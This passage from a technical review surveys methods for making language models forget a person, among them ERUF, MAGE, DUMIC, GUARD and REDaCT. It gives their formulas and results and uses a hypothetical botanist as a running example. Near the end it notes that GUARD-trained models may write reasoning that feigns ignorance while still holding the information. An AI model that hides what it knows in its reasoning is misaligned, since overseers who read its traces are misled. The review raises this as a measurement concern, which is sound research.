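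In the second step, a temporary add-on splits the activity at a layer into a part along d and a part at right angles to it. It leaves the second part alone and damps the first by an amount that depends on a gate:

gate = σ(k × (z − τ)).

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The variable z measures how unusually strong the part along d is, τ is a threshold, and k controls how sharply the gate opens. The gate should stay nearly closed on ordinary text.

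The third step makes the change permanent by training a small set of extra weights. Whenever the gate opens, the system saves the damped model's reply and the original model's factual reply, then trains the model to prefer the damped one. Another loss lowers the total probability of every token in the target's name:

L_name = −average over tokens of log(1 − Σ p(v)),

where the sum runs over the tokens v in the name. Further terms protect the model's behavior on harmless prompts. Without the loss on the name, the original model's factual associations stayed active, even though the model named its subjects in only 3.3% of answers.

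Under their permissive rule, Mahmood and colleagues could recover the subject from a description without the name 70% of the time before ERUF and 21% afterwards. Under the stricter count of names and aliases given earlier, ERUF only about halved how often the model named the subject from a description. ERUF's direction comes from template prompts about a named subject. Adding descriptions to those prompts might reduce recognition further, but the experiment didn't test this.

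In a separate test on four singers, the unlearned model still produced 60% of the missing wording in fill-in-the-blank sentences, down from 79% before unlearning. For direct questions, the figure fell from 74% to 36%. The forgetting was therefore far from complete, even though the model almost never named the subject.

ERUF also failed on some models. An eight-billion-parameter Qwen model named the subjects it was meant to forget in only 3.3% of answers, but words associated with them had 11 times their original probability early in the answer. Versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters didn't show this problem. Mahmood and colleagues also found that the method could suppress related musicians it was supposed to leave alone.

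One of their tables suggests wider damage. They removed five people from a model and then five others, from fields as different as politics and sports. Removing the first five alone cut how often the model named the second five from 80% to 57%. The groups were small, but for Teld this would mean that forgetting one botanist could make the model worse at recognizing others.

Yamashita and colleagues' method, which aims to leave answers to questions without the name unchanged, also works on the model's internal activity. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks this activity into many separate features, to find features that respond to names the model knows and features that respond to invented names. Training on "Mara Teld" would then weaken the features for known names and strengthen those for invented names.

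### Forget data from the model's own memory

Teld can't list what the model knows about her. In *From Anchors to Supervision*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address this problem by having the model write the questions to forget. Teld would supply only her name or a one-line description, so she also wouldn't have to send the company a file of private facts.

Their system, MAGE, asks the model about the target ten times and lists the entities in each reply. It scores an entity v by

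s(v) = number of replies that mention v / number of replies,

and keeps those above a threshold, on the theory that a model repeats what it remembers and varies what it makes up. It then asks about those entities in connection with the target, and so builds a graph of what the model associates with the person. An edge from u to v gets a weight w(u, v), the share of all the entities listed when asking about u that were v.

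The system next takes random walks through the graph. The probability of stepping from u to v is proportional to

w(u, v) × (1 / (1 + visits to v))^a,

so the walk favors strong associations but also moves on to places it has rarely visited, and a larger a makes it explore more. For each step of the walk, the model writes a question whose answer is the target. One example is "Which artist released Blank Space in 2014?", with the answer "Taylor Swift". MAGE therefore trains on reverse questions and aims at the stored link from description to name. It also writes questions about neighbors, such as Ed Sheeran, for the model to keep.

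Li and colleagues tested the data on eight famous people with a seven-billion-parameter Llama model. NPO reduced the share of correct wording in answers about the targets from 68% to 33%, slightly better than the 37% reached with questions that GPT-4o wrote from Wikipedia. But it also reduced the share for neighbors from 69% to 40% and accuracy on general trivia from 41% to 17%, so some of the apparent forgetting must be general damage. Combining gradient ascent with training on the neighbor questions did less harm, leaving 49% for the targets and 58% for the neighbors.

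After the generated questions were checked for accuracy, a forget set made up entirely of false statements worked, surprisingly, about as well as one made up entirely of true ones. Li and colleagues suggest that what the model associates with a person matters more than whether the association is correct. But every question has the target's name as its answer, so the training may just make the model less likely to produce that name after any description of a singer. Separate results for true descriptions, false descriptions and descriptions of other singers would help distinguish these explanations.

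MAGE, like CONFS (described earlier), misses facts that the model has learned but doesn't produce when asked. In a test on an invented author, it missed the author's gender and parents' jobs.

*Who directs the garden?* is also hard for methods that edit a model's parameters directly. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* starts from facts about the entity in Wikidata, turns them into prompts and rewords them. For each prompt, it finds a change δ to the model's internal activity that makes the model answer "Unknown". Changes found separately can point in conflicting directions, so the method adds a penalty that keeps each changed activity h + δ close to the average of the earlier ones:

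λ × ‖(h_j + δ_j) − average of earlier (h + δ)‖².

It then computes the change to a layer's weights in one step:

Δ = R Kᵀ (K₀K₀ᵀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹.

K contains the layer's inputs for prompts about the entity, R the changes needed in its output, and K₀ its inputs for a large sample of other facts. The K₀ term limits the effect on everything else.

On an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the share of correct wording in answers to simple questions fell from 72% to 9%, averaged over 100 entities. For reverse questions, it fell from 88% to 30%. This improves on three other editing methods, which left between 48% and 84% on reverse questions, but the method was still less effective on reverse questions than on simple ones. This is probably because it edits the model's activity at the last token of the entity's name, which a reverse question doesn't contain. Knowledge of neighboring entities also fell,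 from 91% to 72%.

### Cutting the facts behind a deduction

Unlike these methods, DUMIC, from Wang, Niu and colleagues' *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026), looks for facts about other people that would let someone deduce the target. In their example, someone can deduce that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings from the fact that both are children of Arthur and Molly.

DUMIC builds chains of facts by starting at the subject of the target fact, asking the model for related facts, and following the entities in the replies. It also looks for entities that are active in the model's middle layers but don't appear in the reply. On one model, this raised the number of usable chains from 828 to 1,376. Another language model then removes chains that don't support the target. DUMIC also drops any chain containing a fact that the unlearning model doesn't seem to know.

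The remaining chains form a graph, and DUMIC looks for a minimum cut. This is the cheapest set of facts C that breaks every chain:

C* = the cut C with the smallest Σ u(t) over its facts t.

The cost u(t) is the model's confidence in fact t, so the method tends to select low-confidence facts for deletion. It adds them to the forget set, and any ordinary unlearning algorithm can then remove them.

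The test covered 100 facts about Harry Potter's world in two large open models. The unlearning algorithm was NPO, with further training on facts the model should keep. The score in the table is the average relative fall in confidence in the weakest fact of each chain, where 1 means every chain is broken.

| Facts in the forget set | Qwen, 27 billion: chains broken | Nearby facts unchanged | Gemma, 31 billion: chains broken | Nearby facts unchanged |
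|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.56 | 95% | 0.39 | 93% |
| Target and all supporting facts | 0.95 | 61% | 1.00 | 20% |
| Target and minimum cut | 0.88 | 89% | 0.58 | 84% |

On Qwen, the cut achieved most of the benefit of deleting every supporting fact and did far less damage to nearby facts. On Gemma, it left many chains usable. The method also weakened with more targets. On Qwen, its average score over five unlearning algorithms fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200. Training only a small set of extra weights worked much less well, and the score was slightly below zero when this was done with NPO and training on facts to keep. The figures for nearby facts exclude the supporting facts, as in earlier measures of deep unlearning.

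DUMIC addresses only deduction from stored facts, and its penalty for cutting a fact doesn't depend on whom the fact concerns. To add the weights suggested earlier, a developer could multiply the penalty by a large number for facts that concern only people who never asked for removal. The cut with the lowest total penalty would then spare those facts.

Such a cut always exists, because every chain from Teld to the moss begins with a fact about Teld. Deleting all those first facts breaks every chain without removing any fact that concerns only other people.

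### Unlearning in reasoning traces

Reasoning models have to be trained to forget in their reasoning traces as well as their answers. Wang and colleagues' R²MU, which made models' reasoning collapse, applies RMU's random vector to the reasoning steps that the model should forget. It also trains on mathematical reasoning to preserve general ability. Maccoby and Wang found that R²MU still cut a combined score for other knowledge from 0.79 to between 0.55 and 0.59.

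Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *GUARD*, attribute such failures to the fact that most methods penalize what the model should not write without specifying what it should write instead. They found that with gradient ascent, the probability taken from the forgotten words went mostly to other facts and very little to refusals, so the model invented a replacement. When only the final answer was trained to refuse, the reasoning trace could still leak the forgotten information. R²MU also disrupted the point at which the model should stop reasoning and start its answer.

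GUARD therefore gives the model a complete example to copy. A stronger model takes a trace that reveals the fact and rewrites it as reasoning that ends in uncertainty, followed by a refusal. For Teld, a trace in which the model recalls her moss and then her name would become one in which it considers the question and finds no answer.

Training directly on these rewritten traces would conflict with what the model remembers, so GUARD first leaves its parameters alone. It learns a short sequence of artificial tokens that produces the new behavior when added to the prompt. It then trains the model to behave in the same way without those tokens. The loss for forgotten questions in the first stage is

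½ × average loss on the reasoning + ½ × average loss on the answer.

If the trace and the answer were not given equal weight, a long trace would count for far more than the few words of the answer. Yan and colleagues report that, in tests on invented authors and harmful requests, their method produced more forgetting and more coherent replies than competing methods.

REDaCT, the monitoring system that Maccoby and Wang built, uses a small classifier to find leaks. Where it cuts the trace, it inserts a vector that they train by minimizing

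L_refuse + max(0, m₁ − L_leak) + max(0, L_ordinary − m₂),

where each L is small when that kind of continuation is likely. The vector thus makes a refusal likely and a leak unlikely, and keeps ordinary reasoning text from becoming too unlikely. The limits m₁ and m₂ stop either of the last two aims from taking over. When m₂ was too low, the model invented facts, and when it was too high, its reasoning began to collapse.

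The system hardly affected other knowledge, with a score of 0.77 to 0.79, and added about 6% to the response time on forgotten questions. It also blocked leaks in the answers to new questions that combined several forgotten facts. However, these questions seem to have included the author's name, so they don't test recognition from a description.

Both systems can block a name that the model recalls or deduces in writing, and REDaCT also checks the final answer. But they may also block facts that the user supplied. If a gardener pastes in Teld's biography, the trace will repeat some of it, and a classifier that has learned to spot those facts may cut the repeated text. REDaCT's classifier sees the prompt as well as the sentence, so it could learn to allow such repetition, but its training data contained no examples of this.

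GUARD also makes it harder to tell what a model knows by reading its traces. After this training, a model whose trace ends in uncertainty may have no information about Teld, or it may have learned to write as if it had none.

### Removing the link but keeping the description usable

The best outcome for Teld is a model that can't name her from a description but can still reason fully about it. No study in this section tests for that outcome. SUITE tests whether a model reveals forgotten facts, REDaCT tests whether it refuses, and DUMIC tests whether supporting facts survive. A model that became useless whenever a user described Teld could do well on all three.

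Identifying a person from a description and answering other questions about that description may be hard to separate, because both can involve exactly the same words. Given "A botanist directs the Orvel garden and named an alpine moss after her sister", the model should not answer "Mara Teld" when the user asks who she is, but it should answer normally when the user asks how she might plan a new rock garden. Methods such as RMU and ERUF alter the model's activity while it reads, possibly before it reaches the request. A method that trains replies, such as JensUn++, can at least learn from both requests, so it is the more promising place to start.

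The experiment would need fairly few resources. A developer could teach a model about invented people, train it on a set like the one for Teld, and then give it new descriptions and ask for either the person's name or a conclusion that follows from the description. A copy of the model that never learned about these people would serve as the reference. The training would succeed if the model matched that copy on names without doing worse on conclusions.

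Even then, a result on invented people might not carry over to a real botanist, whose name may appear in a large model's training data in several languages and alongside facts that nobody listed. The published tests of JensUn++ cover models only up to nine billion parameters, and those of ERUF and DUMIC only up to about 32 billion.
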